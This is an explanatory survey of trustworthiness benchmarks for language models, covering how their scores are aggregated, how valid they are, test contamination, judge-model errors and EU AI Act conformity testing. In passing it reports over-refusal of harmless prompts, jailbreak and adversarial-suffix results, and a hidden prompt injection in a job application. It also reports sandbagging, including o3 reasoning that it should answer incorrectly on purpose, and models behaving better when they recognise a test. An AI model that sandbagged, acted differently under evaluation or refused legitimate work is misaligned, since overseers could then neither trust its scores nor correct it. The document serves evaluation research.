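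The same word can also refer to different tests. DecodingTrust counts resistance to misleading solved examples in the prompt as part of robustness, while TrustLLM counts declining to answer unfamiliar kinds of question. GPT-4 declined such questions more than 80% of the time, and the weakest models declined 0.4% of the time. A buyer comparing two "robustness" scores needs to know which tests produced them.

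### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Illinois, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 536,000 prompts each. The GPT-4 runs cost about $9,000. The team combined existing datasets with its own. To test privacy, for example, it checked whether the models would reveal email addresses from the published correspondence of Enron, a collapsed American energy company. To test for stereotypes, it wrote statements about 24 demographic groups and counted how often a model agreed with them.

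Programs did most of the scoring by comparing answers with labels. To score toxicity, the researchers used Perspective API, an online classifier of offensive language. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and only the most toxic one counted toward the score.

The results depended heavily on the instructions. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for 0.3% of harmless prompts. When the system prompt told it to ignore OpenAI's policy and be rude, the figure was 100%. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but was easier to mislead. The researchers suggest this may be because it follows instructions more precisely. Small changes in wording also affected privacy. The models revealed a secret they had been told "confidentially" but not one they had been told "in confidence".

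An appendix converts the results into eight scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. GPT-4's toxicity score is 41, but it averaged about 76 under ordinary instructions and 6.5 under hostile ones, so the single score doesn't describe its behaviour in either situation.

Some of the scores also reward a model for being less useful. For questions about events after the models' training, the formula is

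$$R = r + (1-r)\,m$$

where $r$ is the share of questions the model refuses to answer and $m$ is its accuracy on the rest. A model that refuses 90% of the questions and gets half of the others right scores 0.95. One that answers everything and is right 90% of the time scores 0.90. Refusing is often sensible when a model can't know the answer, but the formula doesn't check whether it could have known. The fairness score has a similar weakness. It depends on how much a model's predictions differ between groups, so a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone scores 100. Four of the six small open models in the comparison did score 100, and Wang and colleagues warn that a high fairness score can go with poor predictions.

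The appendix contains two mistakes. It gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the three parts of the privacy score, but the published scores match equal weights. For GPT-4, this changes the result only from 67.2 to 66.1. The text also calls GPT-4 the best model at resisting misleading examples, but the table gives it 77.9 and GPT-3.5 81.3. GPT-4 did better on two of the three parts of that score, but much worse on the third, which tests whether hidden trigger words in the examples lead the model to a wrong answer.

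TrustLLM covered more models, 16, on more than 30 datasets. Depending on the task, it scored them by accuracy, refusal rate, correlation with human judgements or the similarity between a model's answers before and after a change to the input. Closed models generally did better than open ones, although Meta's open Llama 2 models beat them on many tasks. Llama 2 7B refused 57% of a set of harmless prompts, much as Llama 2 did on JailbreakBench. GPT-4 was the best model at recognising stereotypes, but it was right only 65% of the time.

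Sun and colleagues also found that trustworthiness tended to rise with general ability. This raises a question about the validity of such scores, which may partly measure ability. Sun and colleagues published no overall score, but a chart shows the top eight models on each of 31 tests. Performance was uneven across the tests, though ranks don't show how large the gaps between models are. On one stereotype test, nine models tied for first.

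Both sets of results are now dated. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of research on trustworthy language technology, describes the two frameworks as snapshots in time. The code for both is public, so a company can use it to test a newer model, but should first check when the code was last updated and whether the classifiers it relies on still work as before.

### How TrustGen produces new test cases

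Fixed test items go out of date, and developers may train models on them. TrustGen is meant to avoid both problems by generating new items, and anyone can do this with its open toolkit, TrustEval. For a question about social norms, the process works as follows:

1. A program gathers raw material from an existing dataset, from the web or from a language model. In this case, it is the statement that spitting in public is uncivilised.
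2. A second program turns the statement into a question with a known answer. A language model may write the question, "Is spitting in public considered good behavior?", but the answer "No" comes from the original statement.
3. Another language model varies the item by changing its length, its wording or its format, for example from a yes-or-no question to multiple choice.
4. People check whether the rewriting has changed the meaning and whether the item still tests what it should.
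5. After the test, the software converts every result to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages the tasks within each dimension.

Huang and colleagues call the benchmark fully dynamic, but their overview of the modules does not support this for language models. The toxicity test uses none of the three generating programs, and the tests of robustness, stereotypes and ethics start from existing datasets. Rewording an old question makes it harder for a model to recite a memorised answer, but a model that has learned the underlying fact from the dataset still has an advantage.

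New questions also make scores harder to compare. Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 questions right in March and 76% of 200 new ones in September. The model may have become worse, or the new questions may be harder. Chance could also explain the fall, because the difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A tester can compare two versions by running both on the same new questions or by repeating some questions in every round, although developers may eventually learn the repeated ones.

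The generating model can also make errors. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while one that makes the same errors as the generator can score higher. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by not letting a model write complete items for a test it will later take. Human checks also help, but people have to repeat them for each new set of questions, so automation saves less work.

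### What TrustGen found

TrustGen lists 37 models, most of them from 2024: 19 language models, 10 models that also process images and 8 image generators. The language models' overall scores ranged from 74.9 for Claude 3 Haiku to 82.8 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gap between leading models has narrowed since TrustLLM and that some open models now match closed ones. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 82.4 and GPT-4o 82.6. Some models were still so cautious that they handled harmless requests badly.

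Averaging partly explains the narrow range. On advanced AI risk alone, scores ran from 55.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 90.6 for the Chinese model QwQ-32B. Among models that process images, even the averages varied widely, from 47.3 to 75.5.

The results for language models probably contain an error too. For 16 of the 19 models, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for tests of different things. A 10-point error in one of these scores would change a model's overall score by 1.4 points. Only 0.11 points separate the three highest-scoring models, so their order is unreliable until someone corrects the table.

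### When the language and the norms change

The right answer to TrustGen's question about spitting depends on social norms, which vary. *EPT Benchmark*, by Mirbagheri, Mirkamali and colleagues (2025) at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, tests models in Persian on the same six properties as TrustLLM, using Persian-Islamic values as the standard. If a user asks whether it is ethical to charge interest on a loan, the model should explain that Islamic finance prohibits it. A model that defended ordinary bank interest would fail this test but might pass one written in London.

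Experts wrote 1,200 prompts, 200 for each property. ChatGPT compared each answer with the expected one, then a panel of experts reviewed the answers and decided by majority vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average, with 89.6% of its answers meeting the standard, and Qwen 3 the lowest, with 70.4%. Safety was the weakest property for most models. GPT-4o scored 93.0% for robustness but only 56.7% for safety.

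GPT-4o's safety score on TrustGen was 93.7. The contrast with the Persian result is a good reason not to assume that English results apply to Persian. The change of language may not have caused the difference, because the two suites also use different questions, scorers and standards of safety. To find the cause, a tester could ask the model the same questions in both languages, then keep the language the same and change the standard of safety. A company selling a product in several countries likewise can't assume that a single safety or ethics score applies in all of them.

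Small differences on EPT are also weak evidence. Mistral 3 scored 91.5% on ethics and DeepSeek v3 scored 91.0%, a difference of one answer in 200. Mirbagheri and colleagues say they ran no statistical tests because their data are categorical, but standard tests exist for yes-or-no results.

### Combining tests instead of scores

Testing safety and robustness separately can miss failures that occur only when the two are tested together. A model may refuse a plainly worded dangerous request and answer ordinary questions correctly even when they contain odd text, yet comply with the dangerous request once someone adds odd text to it. TRUSTVIS, a tool by Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) in Canada, Japan and Macau, looks for such cases. It first collects a model's answers to risky prompts, and three classifiers vote on whether each answer is safe. If an answer is judged safe, a program adds text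 to the prompt and keeps changing that text until the model gives an unsafe answer or the attempts run out.

In a trial on Llama 2 7B, the program found an unsafe answer for 350 of 520 prompts, or 67%. Because it searches for text that makes the model fail, this is a test of security, although Sun, Song and colleagues call it a test of robustness.

The results also depend on the classifiers' accuracy. For specialised advice, such as medical or legal answers, people agreed with only 37.5% of the classifiers' votes that an answer from the model Vicuna was unsafe. This is evidence against the classifiers more than against Vicuna, since most of the answers they flagged were safe, although the researchers take it as a sign that Vicuna handles such advice poorly. The tests covered only old models, so TRUSTVIS is useful mainly as an example of a method. Averaging separate safety and robustness scores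 can't replace its combined test, because neither score measures what happens when a risky request and a disturbance occur together.

### What an average assumes

Most overall scores are weighted averages:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for property $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, a model that loses ten points on privacy can make up for it by gaining ten on truthfulness. Consider two invented models:

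| Property | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 80 | 90 |
| Safety | 80 | 92 |
| Fairness | 80 | 88 |
| Robustness | 80 | 94 |
| Ethics | 80 | 86 |
| Privacy | 80 | 30 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

If the privacy score is the share of attempts to extract personal data that fail, A leaks the data in 20% of attempts and B in 70%. A hospital would not accept leaked medical records in exchange for better tolerance of spelling errors. A shop that only wants product descriptions written from its public catalogue might reasonably prefer B, so the equal averages would mislead both the hospital and the shop.

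In TrustGen's results, two models that process images have similar average scores but very different scores for privacy and fairness. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 69.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 68.4. Claude scored higher on privacy (82.3 to 44.5), and Gemini scored higher on fairness (93.0 to 61.2).

Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing for every property, which a shared scale from 0 to 100 doesn't ensure. A toxicity score based on the worst of 25 answers, for example, is much harder to raise than accuracy on easy questions. In TrustGen, language models' truthfulness scores span fewer than 10 points, while their scores for advanced AI risk span 35, so advanced AI risk affects the ranking far more even though the two properties have equal weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 4.1 points behind GPT-4o overall, but only 0.3 points behind without advanced AI risk.

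How a team divides up the properties also affects the result, even when every property gets equal weight. Wang and colleagues did not average their eight scores, but doing so gives Llama 2 7B 74.7 and GPT-4 69.2. Three of the eight scores concern robustness, GPT-4's strength. If those three count as one property, Llama 2's lead grows from 5.5 points to 12.6.

### A single score, a profile or a minimum

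There is still a good case for a single score. TrustGen's table for language models contains 133 results, and few buyers can compare that many numbers consistently. They will combine them anyway, if only by impression, and published weights at least let others check and dispute the judgement. A single score that every seller must report also makes it harder for each seller to advertise only its model's best property.

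These are reasons to combine the results for one purpose, with weights that suit it, but not to use one score for all purposes, since the hospital and the shop need different weights. A single score also gives developers a reason to improve whichever property is easiest to raise.

A profile reports each property separately, so a high score on one can't offset a low score on another. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM publish profiles, as did the original HELM. But a profile can still hide failures within a property, as GPT-4's toxicity score of 41 does, so a buyer should also see separate results for ordinary and hostile conditions.

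Some statistics make uneven performance easier to spot. Mirbagheri and colleagues report the standard deviation across properties next to each average, which is 4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4o. A large deviation is a reason to look for a weak property, but it doesn't identify which one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, would leave model A at 80 and lower model B to 74.9. That penalises B's weakness on privacy, but B would still look fairly good.

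Setting a minimum for each property prevents high scores on some from making up for a low score on another. If a buyer requires at least 70 on every property, B fails because of its privacy score, however good the rest are. Someone has to justify each minimum, and chance affects which models pass. A model that has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 74% chance of passing them all. A model slightly below a minimum may also pass by luck. A tester can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the score's confidence interval to exceed the minimum, but this takes more test items.

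Minimum levels don't rank the models that pass. An average can, and it does less harm once the models that fail have been ruled out. A hospital could set strict minimums for privacy and truthfulness, reject every model that misses either, and then rank the rest by an average weighted to suit its own work.

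## Validity of a benchmark score

Suppose a hospital will only buy a model that scores at least 70% on a privacy test, and a supplier offers one that scored 72%. The hospital needs to know whether the 72% could be luck (precision), whether the test measures privacy (construct validity), and whether the model will do as well on the wards as in the test (external validity). A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A test of 100,000 questions about privacy law would give a very precise score, but a model that answers them all correctly may still reveal a patient's address to anyone who asks.

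### Could the score be luck?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions someone could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the 72% comes from 108 correct answers to 150 questions, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 65% to 79%. That range includes the 70% mark, so we can't conclude from the score that the model meets it. The model would need 116 correct answers, or 77%, to bring the lower end of the interval above 70%. The supplier could also ask more questions, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. With a score of 72%, the test would need at least about 1,940 questions for the whole interval to be above 70%.

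The formula assumes that every question adds independent information. If the 150 questions come in groups of five about the same 30 medical records, a model that misreads one record may get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same group, the 150 questions provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 60% and 84%. Running the same questions again averages out random differences between runs, but not the random error from the choice of questions.

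When a system makes no mistakes on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The calculation for certifying a failure rate works here, and the rule of three approximates it. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$ and $e^{-3}$ is about 5%. The limit is again about 1% for 300 trials without a failure, and about 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

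### Reaching the same precision with fewer questions

Many questions in a large benchmark add almost no information about a particular model, because it is nearly certain to get them right or wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, choose questions to suit each model instead. Their method, which Stanford has built into HELM, uses the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$:

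$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is three units higher has a 95% chance. If $P$ is the chance of a correct answer, each answer adds $P(1-P)$ of information about ability, which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so a tester needs 100 well-matched questions or about 550 easy ones to bring it down to 0.2.

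In the calibration phase, the researchers estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions in 22 HELM datasets from the results of 183 language models. To test a new model, the software estimates its ability, picks the question that would add the most information, updates the estimate and repeats. In a trial with Llama 3.1 8B on Civil Comments, a dataset about toxic online comments, the software's estimate over the first 200 questions was closer to the full-dataset result than an estimate from randomly chosen questions. The trial covers only one model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how many questions a tester would save with others.

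Truong and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch ability and the ordinary average score. A high correlation is expected when all models answer the same questions, because the Rasch estimate then depends only on how many each model gets right, so the two rankings must agree.

The difficulty ratings may also become outdated. A question that was hard for earlier models is easy for one trained on it, and the software would count the memorised answer as evidence of high ability. More importantly, adaptive testing only reduces the number of questions needed to score a model and does not affect whether those questions measure the right property.

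### Does the test measure what its name says?

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, and the program had learned to detect the tube. Its performance fell by more than 20% when the images showing drains were excluded.

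Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers say it measures. Psychologists check it in intelligence and personality tests by looking for two patterns. Scores on tests of the same property should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other properties (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for both patterns in benchmark scores using latent factor models, which explain the correlations between many tests by a few underlying abilities. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others. If scores on all three correlate just as strongly with scores on a spelling test, the benchmarks may only be measuring general ability.

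Benchmark makers often don't examine whether their scores are valid. *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on the results.

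Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many took questions from convenient sources. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on them doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

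Those percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, statistical tests would be rare even if the figure for them were off by several points.

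Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Its makers intended it to test multi-step reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring these skills separately, adding reworded questions and keeping some questions secret. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics, but that a claim about logical reasoning in general, based on the same score, needs more support.

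The validity of a score also depends on how well the benchmark is built. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. At least two members of the Stanford-led team scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and the team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. Design averaged 10.8, but implementation, which includes working code and access to the data, averaged 6.2. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and 14 had neither repeated runs nor any estimate of uncertainty. MMLU, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, compared with 11.0 for GPQA.

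BetterBench doesn't assess construct validity, which Reuel and colleagues leave to specialists in each field. It weights all its criteria equally, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining what the benchmark tests. Other people can check and rerun a benchmark that scores well, but it may not suit a particular purpose.

Eriksson and colleagues work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but write in their own name. They started from well-known critiques and followed references and citations to studies from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. Their preprint gives the number of studies as about 100, while the Joint Research Centre's summary, *AI benchmarking* (2025), gives it as about 110. They sort the criticisms into nine groups, which include poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and manipulated scores. The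 review is useful as a list of what to check, but it can't show how common these faults are because the researchers looked only for criticism. Bean and colleagues' percentages are better evidence of how common they are.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety benchmark has poor discriminant validity if a model can do better on it just by becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this in three steps:

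1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for 70.8% of the variance.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

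In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to altered text | 0.66 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
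| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

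AdvGLUE robustness scores correlate with capability about as strongly as scores on the ordinary GLUE questions behind them, which had a correlation of 0.62. An AdvGLUE score is plain accuracy on altered text, so a more capable model scores higher for the same reason that it gets more ordinary questions right. Dividing the score by accuracy on the unaltered text, as the accuracy ratio does, removes some of the effect of capability.

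A similar problem affects the Brier score, one of the Princeton group's measures of how predictable an agent is. On MMLU, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The Brier score is suitable for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy.

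The correlations are uncertain because they come from only 26 models. A standard approximation gives AdvGLUE's correlation a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.83, which includes values below 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low. The models also ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters, and such a wide range of ability makes the correlations higher than they would be among similar models.

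A safety property can be real even if it correlates with capability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, and a hospital that needs correct answers can benefit from this whatever the cause. But a developer who claims credit for a new safety technique has to show an improvement beyond what capability alone would bring. Eriksson and colleagues mention a related argument, that safety and capability are hard to separate because a more capable model can also do more harm.

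A low correlation with capability isn't proof of quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field. If faults like these make the scoring partly random, they could lower the correlation even if the benchmark measures nothing distinct from capability.

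### From the test to actual use

A precise and valid score can still be a poor guide to how a product will perform. Bean and colleagues' count of real-world tasks is one reason to think so. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of medicine that found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most wanted help with. They also repeat a common criticism of exam-based tests, that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions.

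*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that two agents with similar benchmark scores can differ in ways that matter to a company choosing between them. TAU-bench's airline tasks test whether an agent follows company policy, but only some of the simulated customers press for an exception. The researchers took 13 tasks where the customer does this and used a judge model to look for cases where the agent gave way with an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into breaking the policy.

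A solution that passes a benchmark may also not be good enough for real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real programs. Besides passing tests, maintainers care about whether code is readable and easy to maintain.

The best way to check a benchmark's validity is usually to compare its scores with how well models perform in use. A company could run the benchmark on three models, test each model on a sample of the company's past cases, and see whether the models with higher scores make fewer mistakes. Three models are too few to prove much, but a clear mismatch would be a good reason to stop relying on the benchmark.

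### Wrong answer keys

TAU-bench checks the database against an annotated goal state, as *τ-Bench* explains. If the goal state is wrong, an agent that does the right thing fails. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems. Some have wrong passenger details in the answer key, and others require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel. Not every problem is an error in the key, since some tasks are ambiguous or refer to dates that have already passed.

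Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks themselves and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the models averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

Part of the increase comes from how the researchers searched for faults. They began with tasks that agents almost never solved, and removing such tasks raises the average even if the tasks are sound. They then checked the faults by hand, so most are probably real, but this kind of search misses errors that let an agent pass when it shouldn't. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently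 but got no marks for, so the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unknown. Checking a random sample of items would give an estimate of that rate.

Across all fields, Wang and colleagues' auditing agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. Mathematics had the lowest rate, 13.2%, probably because its answers are easy to check. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an earlier version of Claude found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix, but only 58% of its reports matched one of them. Some of the unmatched reports described real faults that were not on the maintainers' list. The tool is useful for deciding which tasks a person should examine, but the true fault rates could be considerably different from those it reports.

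After a benchmark is corrected, several versions circulate under similar names, so a score is hard to interpret unless the seller states which version produced it. For example, the maintainers of TAU-bench released corrected task sets in March 2026 and marked the original as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

### Test questions in the training data

Public benchmarks end up on the web, where developers collect training text. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of GPT-4 with problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model regularly solved problems classed as easy that were published before 5 September 2021, but none published later. The sudden drop suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. Developers rarely help outsiders check for this. In a study of 30 models from 2024, only nine came with information about overlap between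 training and test data.

If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the answers and gets a share $a$ of the other questions right, its score is

$$S = m + (1-m)\,a$$

A model that would otherwise score 60% on a benchmark scores 68% if it has memorised 20% of the answers. Memorisation inflates the scores of weak models most, since a model that would otherwise score 95% gains only one point.

SWE-bench, built at Princeton, shows how memorised answers and faulty tests can affect the same benchmark. Each task gives an agent a bug report from a real software project, and the agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading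 models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. Wang and colleagues' agent, which had no access to OpenAI's report, also flagged the two tasks that the report described as examples.

The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole subset. They matter little when models solve a third of the tasks, but a great deal once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every solvable task. Most of the remaining differences between those models may then come from the faulty tasks. If a test accepts only the original programmer's solution, a model that has memorised it passes while one that writes an equally good solution fails, so a higher score on a saturated benchmark could reflect more memorisation.

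Secret or newly written questions reduce the problem, although new ones make scores harder to compare over time, as with TrustGen. Answers can also leak in ways other than memorisation. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers in online blogs or read a project's later fixes in its version history.

### When judge models disagree with people

A judge model's errors become part of the score. StrongREJECT's comparison of scorers showed that a lax one can make jailbreaks look far more successful than they are, but even a fairly good judge can distort a low failure rate. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If model A gives harmful answers 2% of the time and model B 20% of the time, the judge will report

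$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 11.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.20 \times 0.9 + 0.80 \times 0.1 = 26\%$$

B is ten times as harmful as A but appears only about twice as harmful. A tester who knows the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate can recover the true figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For A, this gives $(0.116 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 2\%$. The correction works only if the judge's rates were measured against people's labels of similar answers, because judges' errors vary with the material.

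Small judges can be much worse than this. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) gave four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters yes-or-no checklists about legal and accessibility requirements. They agreed with the reference labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Reordering the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The study is a single-author preprint with only 49 test cases, and larger judges may do better, but it is still a warning to any company that wants to monitor compliance with a small model on its own machines.

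*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* describes the choice of judge as "a free parameter of the metric", so a tester can change the score by switching judges, without changing the model under test. A seller could try several judges and publish the most flattering result. A buyer should ask which judge produced the score, whether the seller fixed that choice in advance, and how often people agreed with that judge's decisions.

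### Models that recognise a test

Even a correct and secret test measures only how a model behaves while someone is testing it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly on purpose. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and the developer can also cause it. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, while the models' scores on harmless tests stayed the same.

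On a safety test, the greater worry is that a model behaves better than it would in use. For example, an agent might refuse to move money in a simulated bank with obviously invented customers but comply in a real one. Adding more questions of the same kind won't reveal this difference, since they would only measure the test behaviour more precisely.

Logs can provide some evidence. In another case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 considered underperforming and then answered honestly. An ordinary score would be the same if it had never considered underperforming. But written reasoning isn't always a faithful record, so a model may have recognized the test even if its log contains no suspicious remarks. Testers can also make test cases as similar as possible to real requests and compare the results with a sample of real use. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test, although it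 could also mean the real requests were harder.

### When a flawed benchmark can still rank models

Reuel and colleagues argue that most benchmarks can show how models compare with each other, because all the models face the same questions, but can't provide an absolute measure. For example, if errors make half the tasks in a benchmark impossible, a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 40%, and one that solves 60% of them scores 30%. The errors halve both scores but don't change which model ranks higher.

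Sampling error is also often smaller when two models are compared on the same questions. Suppose model A answers 108 of 150 questions correctly and model B answers 98 correctly. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the gap of 6.7 percentage points would have a margin of error of 10.5 points, so B might really be better. If they answered the same questions, only those that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. If A alone was right on 12 questions and B alone on 2, the margin of error is 4.8 points, and A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

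The defence fails when a fault affects some models more than others. Leaked questions help the models that trained on them. Judges can also be biased. Dussert cites a study of job applications in which models preferred applications written by a model from their own family. Errors in the answer key can also affect models unequally. Kirgis and colleagues treated it as one sign of a faulty task if more capable agents failed it more often, and such tasks lower the best agents' rankings. Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks their agent had flagged changed the order of models.

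A ranking is most credible when the gap between scores is large compared with the margin of error, the models were tested on the same version of the benchmark under the same conditions, and the order stays the same after doubtful tasks are removed. The order should also stay the same when the judge or the wording changes. The wording condition is hard to meet, since rewording often changed the order in Brittlebench.

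A ranking can't show that the best model is good enough. If three models leak patient data in 40%, 30% and 20% of attempts, a flawed benchmark may rank them correctly, but a hospital should still reject all three.

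## What conformity assessment requires

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses of a language model, the company selling the system carries out this assessment itself. For example, a firm that sells software using a language model to rank job applications must assess it because recruitment is on the Act's main list of high-risk uses (Annex III). Under the Act, the firm is the provider and an employer who uses the software is a deployer.

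The Act's 2024 text, from the Council of the European Union, sets out the procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of it and postponed the dates.

### The procedure from design to monitoring

The provider starts with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

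Risk management (Article 9) continues throughout the system's life. The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For example, the ranking software might mark down people who write in a second language, or an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page.

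The provider also has to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The firm might require 95% confidence that correcting the typing errors in an application changes the software's recommendation in at most 2% of cases. If it tests 149 randomly chosen applications and no recommendation changes, it has met this threshold, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 5%. Because the threshold must be "prior defined", the firm can't choose it after seeing the result.

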